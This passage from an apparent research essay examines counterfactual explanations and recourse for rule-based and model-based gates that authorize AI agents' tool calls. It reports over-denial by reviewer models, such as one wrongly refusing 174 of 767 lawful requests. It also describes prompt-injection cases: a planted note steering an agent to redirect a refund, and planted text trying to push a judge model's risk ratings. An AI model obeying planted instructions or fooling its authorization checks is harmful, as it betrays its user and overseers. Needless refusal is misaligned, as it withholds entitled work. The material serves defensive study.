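| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

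Without a request for minimality, the models made changes so large that they were almost certain to change the prediction. When o3 had to raise a house's value above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Telling an agent that the gate would have allowed an empty email to a colleague would be similarly uninformative. When the prompt asked for the smallest revision, most revisions were too small to change the prediction. The models found an exact minimal counterfactual 15% of the time on average, and none did so more than 32% of the time on any task.

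The failures seem to occur because the models do not predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly tried to predict its own answer, and it often wrote about the decision boundary as if it were another model's. Unstable predictions do not explain the failures. The researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording. Difficulty with arithmetic does not explain them either, at least for the reasoning models, which picked the nearest of four inputs 98% to 100% of the time.

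The team then gave DeepSeek-R1 70B a six-step plan. It had to propose a revision, predict how it would answer that revision in a new conversation, assess the revision, improve it, repeat this for at least five candidates, and choose the smallest that worked. On house prices, validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033. The model followed the plan, but it often predicted its own answers incorrectly.

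These models are now old, and two studies from 2026 report better results, though on different measures. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten Llama and Qwen models to edit film reviews and short factual texts as little as possible so that their own classification would change. With a plain prompt, the largest model in each family succeeded 82% to 94% of the time and the smallest 3% to 53%. Nobody knows the nearest counterfactual for such texts, so these models may also have changed more than necessary. In the paper's sample prompt, a "dull, predictable" film becomes an "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising" one. When Qwen 72B first listed the decisive words in a review and then edited only those, its edits became smaller, but its success rate fell from 94% to 83%.

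Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps predict what it will do. A second model was given a question and the first model's answer, then predicted the first model's answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. Across 18 models, explanations reduced prediction errors by 11% to 37%. Most of this benefit did not depend on self-knowledge, because explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer worked nearly as well.

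Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening, but chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

Neither 2026 study measured how far a model's counterfactual is from the nearest one, so it is unclear whether newer models get closer. An operator can still treat a model's answer as a suggestion and run the changed request to see whether the decision changes.

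### MetaPermit: a model fills in the fields

MetaPermit, the research gate by Ma and colleagues, restores a finite list of fields by having its model assign values to five attributes. The model bases these values on the user's request, the tool description, the call's arguments and the results of earlier calls.

| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | true, false |
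| How clear is the user's goal? | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| How risky is the action? | high, low |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned |
| Does the request justify the arguments? | aligned, misaligned |

Nine ordered rules then allow or deny the call. They deny it if the user wanted no action, the goal is incomprehensible, or the tool or the arguments are misaligned. They also deny high-risk calls if the goal is ambiguous or the tool is only supporting. They allow other calls, except that a default rule denies any that no other rule covers, such as those with an incomplete set of values. The rules allow eight of the 96 possible combinations of values.

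With so few combinations, one can compute exact counterfactuals again. When the planted note leads Alice's agent to try to send Bob's refund to Eve, the model's values are true, clear, high, direct and misaligned. The only minimal sufficient reason for the denial is that the arguments are misaligned, and the only minimal counterfactual changes that value to aligned. If the model had also labeled Alice's goal ambiguous, ambiguity and high risk together would have been another sufficient reason, and changing the arguments to aligned would no longer have been enough to reverse the denial.

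The model's values still vary from run to run. Ma and colleagues ran 50 authorization queries 20 times each with identical inputs, using MiniMax-M2.7. They compared MetaPermit with a direct judge, which was the same model asked only for a verdict. MetaPermit gave the same verdict in all 20 runs for 42% of the queries, and the direct judge did so for 32%. The paper's headline figure of 31% more consistent decisions is the relative increase from 32% to 42%. On average, 90% of MetaPermit's runs on a query gave its most common verdict for that query, compared with 87% for the direct judge.

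The advantage is modest, and its cause is uncertain. A difference of five queries out of 50 could be due to chance. Also, only the MetaPermit prompt includes a warning that tool results may contain planted instructions, although the paper describes the output format as the only difference between that prompt and the direct judge's.

All five values stayed the same across runs for three of the 50 queries. The rules gave a constant verdict for 18 of the other 47, since many combinations of values lead to the same decision. Even with a constant verdict, the gate might deny a call for a misaligned tool in one run and for misaligned arguments in the next, and each denial would have a different counterfactual. In normal use, MetaPermit hides this variation because it stores the values for a query and reuses them if an identical one arrives. Anyone who reruns a query to test an explanation has to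 bypass the stored values.

A counterfactual also means something different here than in GlassGate, where "had the domain been internal.corp" refers to a value that the agent writes into the call. "Had the arguments been judged aligned with the request" refers to a judgement by another model, which the agent cannot edit directly. To act on it, the agent has to work out which arguments that model would judge aligned, such as Bob's account number. Alice could also change her request to name Eve.

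Someone might instead try to change the model's judgement through the text it reads. Ma and colleagues tested this on 95 malicious calls. They planted text that disclosed the attributes and rules and told the model which values to give. The text lowered the risk value from high to low for 17% of the calls, but no call got through because the model still judged the arguments misaligned in all 95.

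In the version tested, a single prompt that includes the tool results produces all five attribute values. Retrieved text could therefore influence whether the user wants an action and how clear the goal is, although according to the paper it cannot affect these two attributes because they depend only on the user's request. The first value changed for two calls (2.1%) and the second for one (1.1%), so few that the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

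### True of the rules, the model or the world

Suppose Alice reads that the gate blocked a transfer to Eve because the recipient did not match her request, and that it would have allowed a transfer to Bob. This explanation contains three claims. First, the rules deny calls with misaligned arguments and would have allowed this one with aligned arguments. Second, the model judges Eve's account misaligned and Bob's aligned. Third, Alice wanted the money to go to Bob. Each claim can be false while the others are true, and each needs a different test.

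Running the rules on the relevant combinations of values tests a claim about them, and for MetaPermit a program can check all 96 combinations. The result is certain for the rules but covers nothing else. Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026) make the same distinction in *CAGE*, a system that checks whether an action stays safe if its input data are slightly wrong. If the policy is an executable program, CAGE certifies the policy itself. If a trained model stands in for the policy, the certificate covers only that model, and they measure separately how well the model matches the policy.

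Testing a claim about the model's behaviour requires repeated runs of both the original and the changed request, each in a fresh conversation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticizes existing tests of self-explanations for treating a single run as definitive. It also helps to change only the circumstance that the explanation cites. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 50 scenarios in which the operation stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, a refund might be lawful under an active delegation and forbidden once someone has revoked the delegation. Each scenario has two lawful and two forbidden versions, so a reviewer that always blocks gets half of them wrong.

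Jing and colleagues tested eight reviewers on 160 of these versions. Two of them, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, made no mistakes, but another, Nemotron, allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations. The researchers also tested three models on 1,215 requests from public access policies, using the policy engines' decisions as the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1%, Safeguard on 84.2% and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on 69.4%. Safeguard wrongly denied 174 of the 767 lawful requests. For example, it refused Diana access to an expense claim she had submitted, because it did not apply the rules that submitters count as editors and editors as viewers.

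Some blocks involve no judgement. When the researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured review with findings and evidence, between 117 and 124 of its 160 answers, depending on the run, did not follow the required format, so the gate could not read them and blocked the operation. Telling those users that they lacked permission would be false. The correct counterfactual is that the gate might have allowed the operation if the reviewer's answer had been readable.

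MetaPermit has a similar weakness. If it cannot parse the model's output, it marks the goal as incomprehensible, the risk as high, and the tool and arguments as misaligned. The rules then deny the call because the goal is marked incomprehensible. That explanation is accurate about the rules, but the model's output may have rated the goal as clear.

Rerunning the model any number of times cannot establish whether Alice wanted to pay Bob. Someone has to ask her or read her request. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cannot check whether the field values the model supplies are correct.

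Fields that no model wrote can also be wrong. In an example by Delattre and colleagues, a gate approves a payment because a record labelled as a credit check shows a risk score of 0.46, below the limit of 0.60. The label is out of date. The record came from a sanctions screening, where the limit is 0.52, and the current score may be as high as 0.56. The gate would still approve the payment if only the label were corrected, because 0.46 is below 0.52, or if only the score were corrected, because 0.56 is below 0.60. It would deny the payment only if both were corrected. Rerunning the rules on the stored record would give the same approval every time, but a fresh record from the screening service would expose the mistake.

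For authorization, even people with all the evidence may disagree about the facts. Three security experts independently labelled Jing and colleagues' 200 scenario versions, using the same policy, request and evidence that the models were given. They agreed on 186 and settled the other 14 by discussion.

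## Recourse: changes the agent or its user can make

A counterfactual can be true of the rules, the model and the world and still name a change that its recipient cannot make. An analyst cannot act on "if you had been an administrator" any more than a loan applicant can act on "if you had been ten years younger". Recommending an action requires knowing which fields the recipient can change and what else changes when they do.

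### Actionable fields

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering actionable input variables. Income is actionable and age is not. Some variables can change in one direction only: a person without a doctorate can earn one, but nobody can give one back. Applied to a gate g that has blocked a request x, their problem is:

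minimize cost(a; x) subject to g(x + a) = allow and a ∈ A(x)

Here a is an action (a set of changes to fields), x + a is the request after those changes, and A(x) is the set of actions this person can take from x. The problem is to find the lowest-cost action in A(x) that gets the request allowed. If A(x) contained every possible change and the cost were the number of changed fields, the solution would be a minimal counterfactual with the fewest changed fields. Restricting the actions to A(x) can mean that the solution changes more fields, or that there is no solution.

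If the search covers every action in A(x) and finds no change that works, the person provably has no recourse. Ustun and colleagues' solver can prove this in under a tenth of a second for linear models, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. For GlassGate, a program can try every possible request. A search that stops early can't prove that there is no recourse, because it may have missed a change that works.

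Ustun and colleagues trained credit models on data about 30,000 people and varied a standard setting that makes a model rely on fewer features. The setting had little effect on accuracy. At low values everyone who was refused credit had recourse, but at high values some people had none. The median person also had to move some feature by at least 39 percentiles of the population, up from 20. One obstacle was a feature that recorded whether a person had *ever* defaulted on a loan. A lender could record recent defaults instead, so that people could recover from an old one.

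GlassGate has a similar field, the violation count. Its rule R6 blocks any call with admin scope from a caller with two prior violations. If the count never falls, that caller can never make such a call again, whatever the reason. The operator could restore recourse by counting only recent violations, which would keep most of the rule's protection.

### Changing one field changes others

The expression x + a treats the fields as independent, so that changing one leaves the rest alone. Karimi and colleagues argue that this is often false, and that advice based on it can be impossible to follow or cost more than it needs to. They separate two questions. The first asks which profile would have received the loan, and the nearest counterfactual answers it. The second asks which actions would have produced such a profile, and answering it takes a causal model, a description of how the variables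 affect one another. An action is then an intervention: the person sets some variables, and the model determines what happens to the others. For a gate, the problem becomes:

minimize cost(a; x) subject to g(xₐ) = allow and a ∈ A(x)

The only new symbol is xₐ, the request after the action's effects have reached every field. The goal is to find the easiest thing to *do* that would make the gate allow the request, taking side effects into account.

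The write-scope email from GlassGate shows why side effects matter. Its caller has no authorization and two prior violations, and one of its six minimal counterfactuals is to remove the credentials and obtain elevated authorization. Suppose the company grants elevated authorization only through an administrator session, which also sets the scope to admin. The user removes the password and opens such a session. R1 and R4 no longer match, but R6 does, because the scope is now admin and the caller has two violations. The email is blocked again, even though the counterfactual was true.

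Side effects can also make recourse easier. Suppose the read-scope email had declared its intent as external_share. R1 would still match, and R5 would also match because of the personal data. If the recipient, tool and declared intent must stay the same, two flags have to change, one for credentials and one for personal data. But if the credentials and personal data come from the same page of the notes, the agent can clear both flags by deleting that page. A cost function that counts fields would record two changes, although the agent takes only one action.

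Causal models are hard to obtain because observational data alone do not generally determine them. Karimi and colleagues found that the vast majority of published methods solve the simpler problem instead. A gate's operator is better placed than a lender to obtain a causal model, because much of the causal chain from an edited file to a changed field is the operator's own software. The operator can run the detector on the edited file and see the result. People still have to supply information about how the organization works, such as which route leads to elevated authorization.

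### Who can change which field

Karimi and colleagues sort variables into three groups. A bank balance is actionable. A credit score is mutable but non-actionable, because a person can affect it only indirectly, for example by paying debts on time. A birthplace is immutable. With an agent, what is actionable also depends on who is acting, since the agent, its user and an administrator have different powers. GlassGate's ten fields divide roughly as follows.

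| Who can change it | Fields | How |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | tool, scope level, declared intent | writes a different call |
| The agent, indirectly | flags for credentials, personal data and financial data | edits the content, and the detector runs again |
| The user | target domain | chooses another recipient |
| An administrator | role, level of authorization | grants or withdraws it |
| Nobody | number of prior violations | past events stay as they are |

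The table lists the target domain under the user, although the agent writes it into the call. The agent could send the notes to a different address, but the user decided that the contractor should have them. The same can be true of a field higher up in the table. For example, if the contractor needs the password to do the work, the agent should not delete it without asking. So A(x) should contain only changes that a party is both able and allowed to make.

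Explanations for smart homes already filter changes in a similar way. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) generates counterfactuals for homes in which rules switch devices on and off. Its method generally discards changes that no user can make, such as different weather. If a user can make a change only indirectly, the method looks for a rule that would produce the change and checks whether the user can satisfy that rule's conditions. A gate could treat the authorization level the same way and suggest the form the user has to submit. In a 17-person study, participants preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem and ordinary causal explanations when they were short of time. With so few participants this is only a hint, but a user whose email is stuck does want to fix a problem.

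Without such a filter, a minimal counterfactual can be useless or improper advice. Suppose an analyst with elevated authorization asks an agent to delete some old project files on the company's own servers. The agent correctly declares the intent as destructive, and R3 blocks the call because the analyst is not an administrator. There are three minimal counterfactuals, each with one field:

- The gate would have allowed a different tool, such as one that reads files. The files would still be there.
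- It would have allowed a different declared intent. The declaration would be false, and the gate would let through exactly what R3 exists to stop.
- It would have allowed the deletion if the user were an administrator. Making the analyst one would fix this request, and would also exempt every later deletion by the analyst from R3.

All three counterfactuals are true, but an operator should not want anyone to act on any of them. The analyst can reasonably ask an administrator to look at the files and delete them instead. This satisfies the third counterfactual, since the caller's role is then admin, but only because a different person makes the call. A search that only varies field values cannot distinguish this from promoting the analyst to admin.

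### EXTree: pricing changes to a denied request

A similar problem arises in access control, the older field that deals with who may open which file. *EXTree* (Chowdary and Sural, 2026) generates advice for attribute-based access control, in which rules test attributes of the user, the resource and the circumstances. In *EXTree*, every rule grants access, and the system denies any request that no rule covers.

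EXTree stores the rules as a tree. Each inner node tests one attribute, each branch stands for a value of that attribute, and a request that reaches a leaf gets access. If no branch fits, the request stops at the last node it reached, called the deny node. A change-cost function assigns a non-negative number to changing an attribute from one value to another. The default ranges are 0 to 40 for circumstances, 50 to 90 for attributes of the user and 80 to 100 for attributes of the resource.

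The search for advice starts at the deny node. Moving up the tree adds no penalty, while moving down a branch that contradicts the request adds the penalty for changing that attribute. The search stops at a maximum depth or number of changes. A greedy version returns the first leaf it finds, and a thorough version returns the leaf with the lowest total penalty within those limits.

In the worked example, a human resources (HR) manager with medium clearance requests access. The policy's three rules admit administrators, interns with medium clearance, and HR managers with low clearance. Changing department has a cost of 50, changing clearance 70, and changing role 80. A depth-first search returns a change from medium to low clearance. A search that tries low-cost changes first returns a move from HR to Finance.

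The second suggestion does not work under the rules as printed, because none of them allows a manager from Finance, so the manager would transfer and be denied again. Running the altered request through the rules before showing the advice would catch this. The rules would allow the request if the requester had low clearance, were an administrator or were an intern, but none of these changes is sensible for one file. A rule that allows managers with low clearance but denies those with medium clearance looks like a mistake, and it would be more sensible to change the rule.

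Chowdary and Sural tested the search on two artificial policies and a small policy modelled on a hospital. They varied which attributes were near the root of the tree. The table shows results for the greedy search that tries easy changes first.

| Policy | Attributes near the root | Denials with advice | Average cost | Average changes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 1,000 rules | most informative | 0% | – | – | – |
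| | costly to change | 95% | 134 | 3.6 | 1.2 ms |
| | cheap to change | 93% | 107 | 3.7 | 7.6 ms |
| Artificial, 2,000 rules | most informative | 80% | 446 | 7.2 | 23.8 ms |
| | costly to change | 100% | 211 | 3.8 | 2.2 ms |
| | cheap to change | 100% | 200 | 4.0 | 10.9 ms |
| Hospital, 6 rules | most informative | 100% | 89 | 1.4 | 0.05 ms |
| | costly to change | 100% | 89 | 1.4 | 0.04 ms |
| | cheap to change | 100% | 75 | 1.0 | 0.13 ms |

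Putting high-cost attributes near the root makes the search fast, because a request then usually fails on a low-cost attribute and the search stays among low-cost changes. But the search does not always find the lowest-cost change. On the hospital policy, even the thorough search found changes with an average cost of 89 in that tree, while the greedy search found changes averaging 75 for the same denials in the tree with low-cost attributes at the root. The result therefore depends on how the tree is arranged as well as on the policy.

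The advice itself is a bigger obstacle than the speed of the search. On the artificial policies, it asks for almost four changes on average, which few users would consider practical. The researchers also assigned the costs of the changes, and no users took part, so the experiments show how well the search minimizes those costs but not whether anyone could follow the advice.

EXTree also has a visibility function, which sets how much a given person may learn about an attribute, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chowdary and Sural tested a version that only distinguishes visible from hidden. The search excludes any path through a hidden value. For example, if the system hides the value "Finance" from the manager, the advice changes to lowering the clearance. In the smaller artificial policy, the search found advice for every denial when at least 80% of the values were visible, for 53% of denials when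 half were visible, and for none when 30% or fewer were visible. A user who receives no advice cannot tell whether no change would help or whether the system is hiding one that would.

### LeanGuard: repairing the agent's call

An agent can change its call immediately, so software can work out the corrected call and hand it over. The gate in *LEANGUARD* checks calls against policies written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. After a block, a search can look for an edited call x′ in a finite list of candidates C that meets two conditions:

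EditOK(x, x′) and g(x′) = allow

The first condition, EditOK, tests whether an edit preserves the user's intent. The second requires that the policy allow the edited call with the account and the session's history unchanged. Suppose an account has a budget of 100 units and has spent 60. A further purchase of 70 would exceed the budget, and the search can reduce it to 40 if the task allows a smaller amount. Without EditOK, the search could also propose buying something else.

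Someone lists up to 32 candidate edits in order of preference, and the search uses this order instead of a cost function. It returns the first edit for which it can prove both conditions. If it finds none, a workable edit may still exist outside the list.

The experiment used recorded sessions in which small language models served simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. The study sorts the gate's 1,613 denials by what would have fixed them. The last column adds who would have had to act.

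| What would fix it | Denials | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Different argument values | 252 | the agent |
| A tool from the agent's own set | 534 | the agent |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 | the agent, sometimes with the customer |
| The customer's approval | 185 | the customer |
| Nothing, since the action was already done | 191 | nobody |
| Nothing, since the policy forbids the action | 153 | nobody |

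Editing the arguments can help only with the first group. The search had candidates for 205 of those 252 denials and proved a repair for 88, taking a median of 2 milliseconds per denial. Of these repairs, 64 sent a refund to the order's original payment method, and 18 paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate. The search proved a repair for 64 of 65 denied returns but only 4 of 58 denied requests for bill payments.

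The search ran after the sessions had ended, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases the agent later made the same correction without help, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests that the repairs were sensible, but it doesn't show that giving agents the repairs would have raised success in the other 66, because an agent that finds the right correction probably also handles the rest of the task better.

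The proof guarantees that the policy admits the repaired call and that EditOK accepts it. The customer might still reject the call if EditOK is poorly written. For example, paying by card keeps the flight change, but it charges a customer who meant to use a certificate and might rather keep the old flight. LeanGuard ties a customer's approval to the exact arguments shown, so approval for one payment cannot authorize another. The agent should therefore check with the customer before using a repair that changes who pays or how.

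### Objections to recourse as an ideal

Some philosophers value recourse because people who know how to reverse a decision can plan around it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, accept that this has some value but deny that actionable explanations are ethically the best kind. In their main example, a bank's model refuses a loan to a 65-year-old mostly because of age. The explanation "If you had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 more, you would have received the loan" is true and actionable. A method that looks only for actionable changes will never produce "If you were five to ten years younger", because the applicant can't act on it. Yet that explanation gives the main reason for the refusal, and the applicant might have legal grounds to object to that reason.

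They also argue that recourse shifts responsibility to the person who receives it. Suppose a fire spreads through an apartment building because the landlord used illegal, flammable materials. It also would not have spread if the tenants had owned no furniture and installed fountains along the walls, and the tenants can act only on this second explanation. The same problem is less absurd and more likely with agents. If a gate blocks an email because the operator forgot to list a contractor's domain as trusted, the advice to send the notes some other way may well work, but the next user will run into the same block.

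One reply is that a search for recourse can also expose the institution's faults. In Ustun and colleagues' credit experiment, an audit showed that some people had no recourse because of the feature for past defaults. Ustun and colleagues also suggest that a model may be legally contestable if 15 of a person's 16 ways to reverse its decision are. But this works only if someone examines the results for such faults. The user with the blocked email has easy recourse, so an audit for people without recourse would not flag the case.

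Costs also differ between people. A method might advise someone to cut non-essential spending and count their church donations as non-essential without consulting them. EXTree's example likewise assigns a cost of 50 to a change of department, regardless of who has to move. Letting users set their own costs would help, but Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think it makes "explanation hacking" worse. A complex model can have thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, and whoever chooses among them can choose one that hides a bias. The term is modelled on the practice of analysing data in many ways until a result looks significant. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh recommend that developers register their assumptions and methods in advance.

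The danger is smaller for a gate with a few fixed rules. An operator can show all six minimal counterfactuals for the write-scope email, or publish the costs before the first denial. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want every decision to come with an explanation of its core reasons, with recourse as a separate recommendation, but they leave open how to identify those reasons. For fixed rules, the minimal sufficient reasons are a natural candidate. When a language model is the judge, identifying the core reasons remains as hard as they say.

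*Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) points out that a fair classifier does not guarantee fair recourse. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on everyone and another without anyone under 35, then set both to approve the same share of people. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. A gate could likewise block two teams equally often and still give them unequal recourse, if one has an administrator nearby and the other waits two days for a reply.

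All these methods take the decision rule as given. As *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) puts it, recourse "considers the classifier as fixed but ascribes agency to the individual". Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object that "recourse" ordinarily includes disputing a decision, but the technical literature uses it for ways of complying with one. If the gate wrongly blocks an email, the user may have excellent recourse in the technical sense and still want the block reversed.

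## What it takes to contest a gate's decision

To get an operator to reverse a block, a user needs grounds for saying the gate should have allowed the request as it stood.

### Looking back at a decision

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as the provision of information that someone can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, reviewed or corrected, or that the procedure be run again. They contrast this with recourse, which takes a refusal as correct and concerns what the applicant can do next. In recourse, the lender and the applicant cooperate, since one gives advice and the other follows it. An applicant who contests a refusal suspects it was wrong, and the lender may not want her to find the mistake.

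Evidence against a gate's decision meets the trigger standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Huang and Grote define contestability by the trigger standard, so an explanation can serve its purpose even if the reviewer confirms the decision. A gate that can escalate already has a way to start a review.

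Huang and Grote then ask whether counterfactuals supply this evidence, and work through three kinds of fault.

The first is discrimination. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and an algorithm that considered his personality test results rejected him. He could hardly complain about the test unless a better score would have got him an interview. But this counterfactual was not enough, because he also had to show that his illness caused the low score and that it did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point. The counterfactual "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" might be enough without such evidence.

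The second fault is a pattern that holds in general but not for one person. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that it wouldn't have predicted this if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets like his often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual helps him by showing which pattern the model relied on, but he has to know enough medicine to see why it doesn't apply to him.

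The third is an error in the data. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank told her the ratio below which it would have approved her, she could calculate that hers is already lower and would notice the error. But the bank might give her a counterfactual about something else. Huang and Grote think it would be simpler and more reliable to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

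### What a counterfactual proves

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) set a stricter standard in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, asking what evidence should make a decision maker, by its own principles, reverse a decision.

Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay a loan and 0 if not. The lender wants to approve exactly the applicants with y = 1, but it cannot observe y in advance. It can only consider the applicant's features x, such as income. If p(x) is the true probability of repayment given those features, and τ is the probability the lender requires, then the decision the features warrant is

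d(x) = approve if p(x) > τ, and refuse otherwise.

The lender doesn't know p either. It uses a trained model's estimate p̂ and the features on record x̃, which may contain errors. Its actual decision d̂(x̃) is to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ.

These definitions give four levels of contestability. The table lists them from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest, and its last column applies each level to a wrongful block by a gate with written rules.

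| Level | Refused loan | Blocked tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The applicant would have repaid. | The action would not have done the harm that the rules are meant to prevent. |
| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true features warrant approval. | The rules allow the request once every field has its true value. |
| Somewhere contestability | The lender decides some very similar case wrongly. | The gate decides some very similar request wrongly. |
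| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some very similar case. | This does not arise, because the rules estimate no probability. |

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a counterfactual reaches only the third level. In one of their experiments, a model trained on German credit data refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344, but would have accepted the same applicant for 1,382. That looks absurd, and the applicant might well demand the loan. Their argument against reversing the refusal on this evidence can be laid out as follows:

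1. The model refused this applicant and would have accepted a nearly identical one.
2. Two applicants this similar should get the same decision.
3. So the model decides at least one of the two cases wrongly.
4. Nothing in steps 1 and 2 shows which one.
5. A lender has to reverse a decision only on evidence that this particular decision is wrong.
6. So the counterfactual does not oblige the lender to reverse the refusal.

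A slightly adapted version of their counterexample shows that step 4 is right. Suppose applicants differ only in a score between 0 and 1, the score equals the true probability of repayment, and the lender requires a probability above 0.5. The model is faulty and accepts everyone who scores between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant with 0.20, who learns that 0.26 would have been enough. She has found a real error, because the model should not accept a score of 0.26, but it was correct to refuse her.

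Step 2 can also fail. A lender may treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, even if they are otherwise very similar, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign a contract.

The argument is valid, and it doesn't conflict with Huang and Grote, because step 5 is about the standard for overturning a decision. An error in a nearby case could still trigger a review, although Freiesleben and colleagues consider such an error a weak signal, since most models make errors somewhere.

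They propose three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal, including an incorrect feature value whose correction changes the decision, and overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that the model does not take into account. For example, a student whose work software flags as cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. They prove that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the decision maker makes the best possible use of it.

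The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models, called predictive multiplicity. Suppose a lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, and 70 of them refuse an applicant while 30 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 models are wrong, so the procedure errs on this applicant at least 30% of the time. That rate is not the chance that her refusal is wrong, because if refusing her is correct, the mistaken models are the 30 that approve. The disagreement is a good reason for a person to review the case, but by itself it does not meet the overturn standard.

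### Does the argument hold for written rules?

Once GlassGate's fields have values, its rules have no hidden probability to estimate. If those values are true, the rules therefore give the correct decision by the operator's own standard.

Step 2 of the argument then fails. The read-scope email with credentials and the same email without them differ in one field but should get different decisions, because R1 exists to separate them. So the counterfactual "the gate would have allowed this email without the credentials" is not evidence of an error. The conclusion still stands, since a user cannot demand a reversal based on the counterfactual alone.

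A counterfactual from written rules can contribute more to an appeal than one from a lender's model. Suppose the user can prove, with evidence from outside the gate, that the file contains no credentials. Together with the counterfactual, this shows that the gate should have allowed the email under the operator's own rules, which meets the overturn standard. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a similar result for incorrect feature values, but they have to assume that the model is correct, which they admit may seem a strong premise. For written rules, this premise is true by definition.

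The original argument applies again if the dispute is about the intent of a rule. Two requests that would do the same harm should get the same decision, even if the rules treat them differently. Suppose one of the tools that no rule mentions posts messages to a chat channel with outside members. GlassGate blocks a user's email because it contains a password, and she learns from the counterfactual that it would have let her post the same password in the chat. Allowing the chat post would defeat the rule's purpose, so citing the counterfactual in her appeal gives the operator a reason to block the chat tool, not to release her email.

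GlassGate's fields also involve prediction, because a detector sets the credentials flag and can make mistakes. If deleting one harmless word from a file clears the flag, the detector is wrong about one of the two versions, possibly the edited one. The argument applies in full when a language model gives the verdict, and repeated runs can then replace the 100 models. A request that the model allows in 40% of runs and blocks in the rest deserves human review.

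### Five grounds for contesting a gate's decision

**A wrong field value.** Suppose the setup notes in the read-scope email contain no password, only the line "password: choose your own", and the detector flags that line. The user knows what the notes contain, so she can spot the error from the counterfactual about credentials. The other two single-field counterfactuals, about the domain and the tool, are just as true but wouldn't help her find it. Aisha's remedy works better here too. If the operator shows the user all ten field values, she can find the wrong one, and a reviewer can correct it and rerun the rules.

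The second run matters because a correction does not always change the decision. For example, R4 would still block the write-scope email. If the log wrongly gives the user two prior violations, correcting the count does not release the read-scope email either, because R6 applies only to admin scope. She should still ask for the correction, since the false count could block a later request.

A shop's gate uses a language model to judge the risk of refunds. It blocks a refund to a customer with a foreign-sounding name but would have allowed the same refund under a local name. If repeated runs under both names confirm the difference, this counterfactual is enough to expose the fault, because the name should not affect the decision. But the customer may never see it, because a search for recourse, which looks for changes the customer could make, would leave names out. Huang and Grote observe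 that the features a person can change and the features a decision should ignore hardly overlap, so one counterfactual will rarely serve for both recourse and contesting.

The definition of "minimal" also matters. In one of their examples, Kenji would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. By the employer's measure, the extra year is the smaller change. They argue that he may still rely on the counterfactual about race, because people can reasonably disagree about any such measure. The definitions used here for gates avoid this problem because they apply minimality to sets of fields. Changing Kenji's race alone would have changed the decision, so race is a minimal counterfactual set however large someone considers that change.

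**Missing evidence.** Suppose the password in the notes is a temporary login that the company created for this contractor, who has to replace it on first use. The gate has read every field correctly, but no field records whom a password belongs to. A counterfactual can only vary fields that the gate reads, so it can't mention this fact. It can still show the user what she has to rebut, as it did for Yaojun. From "The gate would have allowed the email without credentials", she can infer that the gate treats any password as something to keep from the recipient. She then has to explain why this one is different, and a person has to judge her explanation because the rules don't take it into account.

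A rule can cover more than the operator intended. Suppose an employee asks an agent to send her own CV to a recruiter. The email contains personal data, the declared intent is external_share and the recipient is outside the company, so R5 blocks it. All the values are correct, but if the operator wrote R5 to protect other people's data, the rule covers a harmless case.

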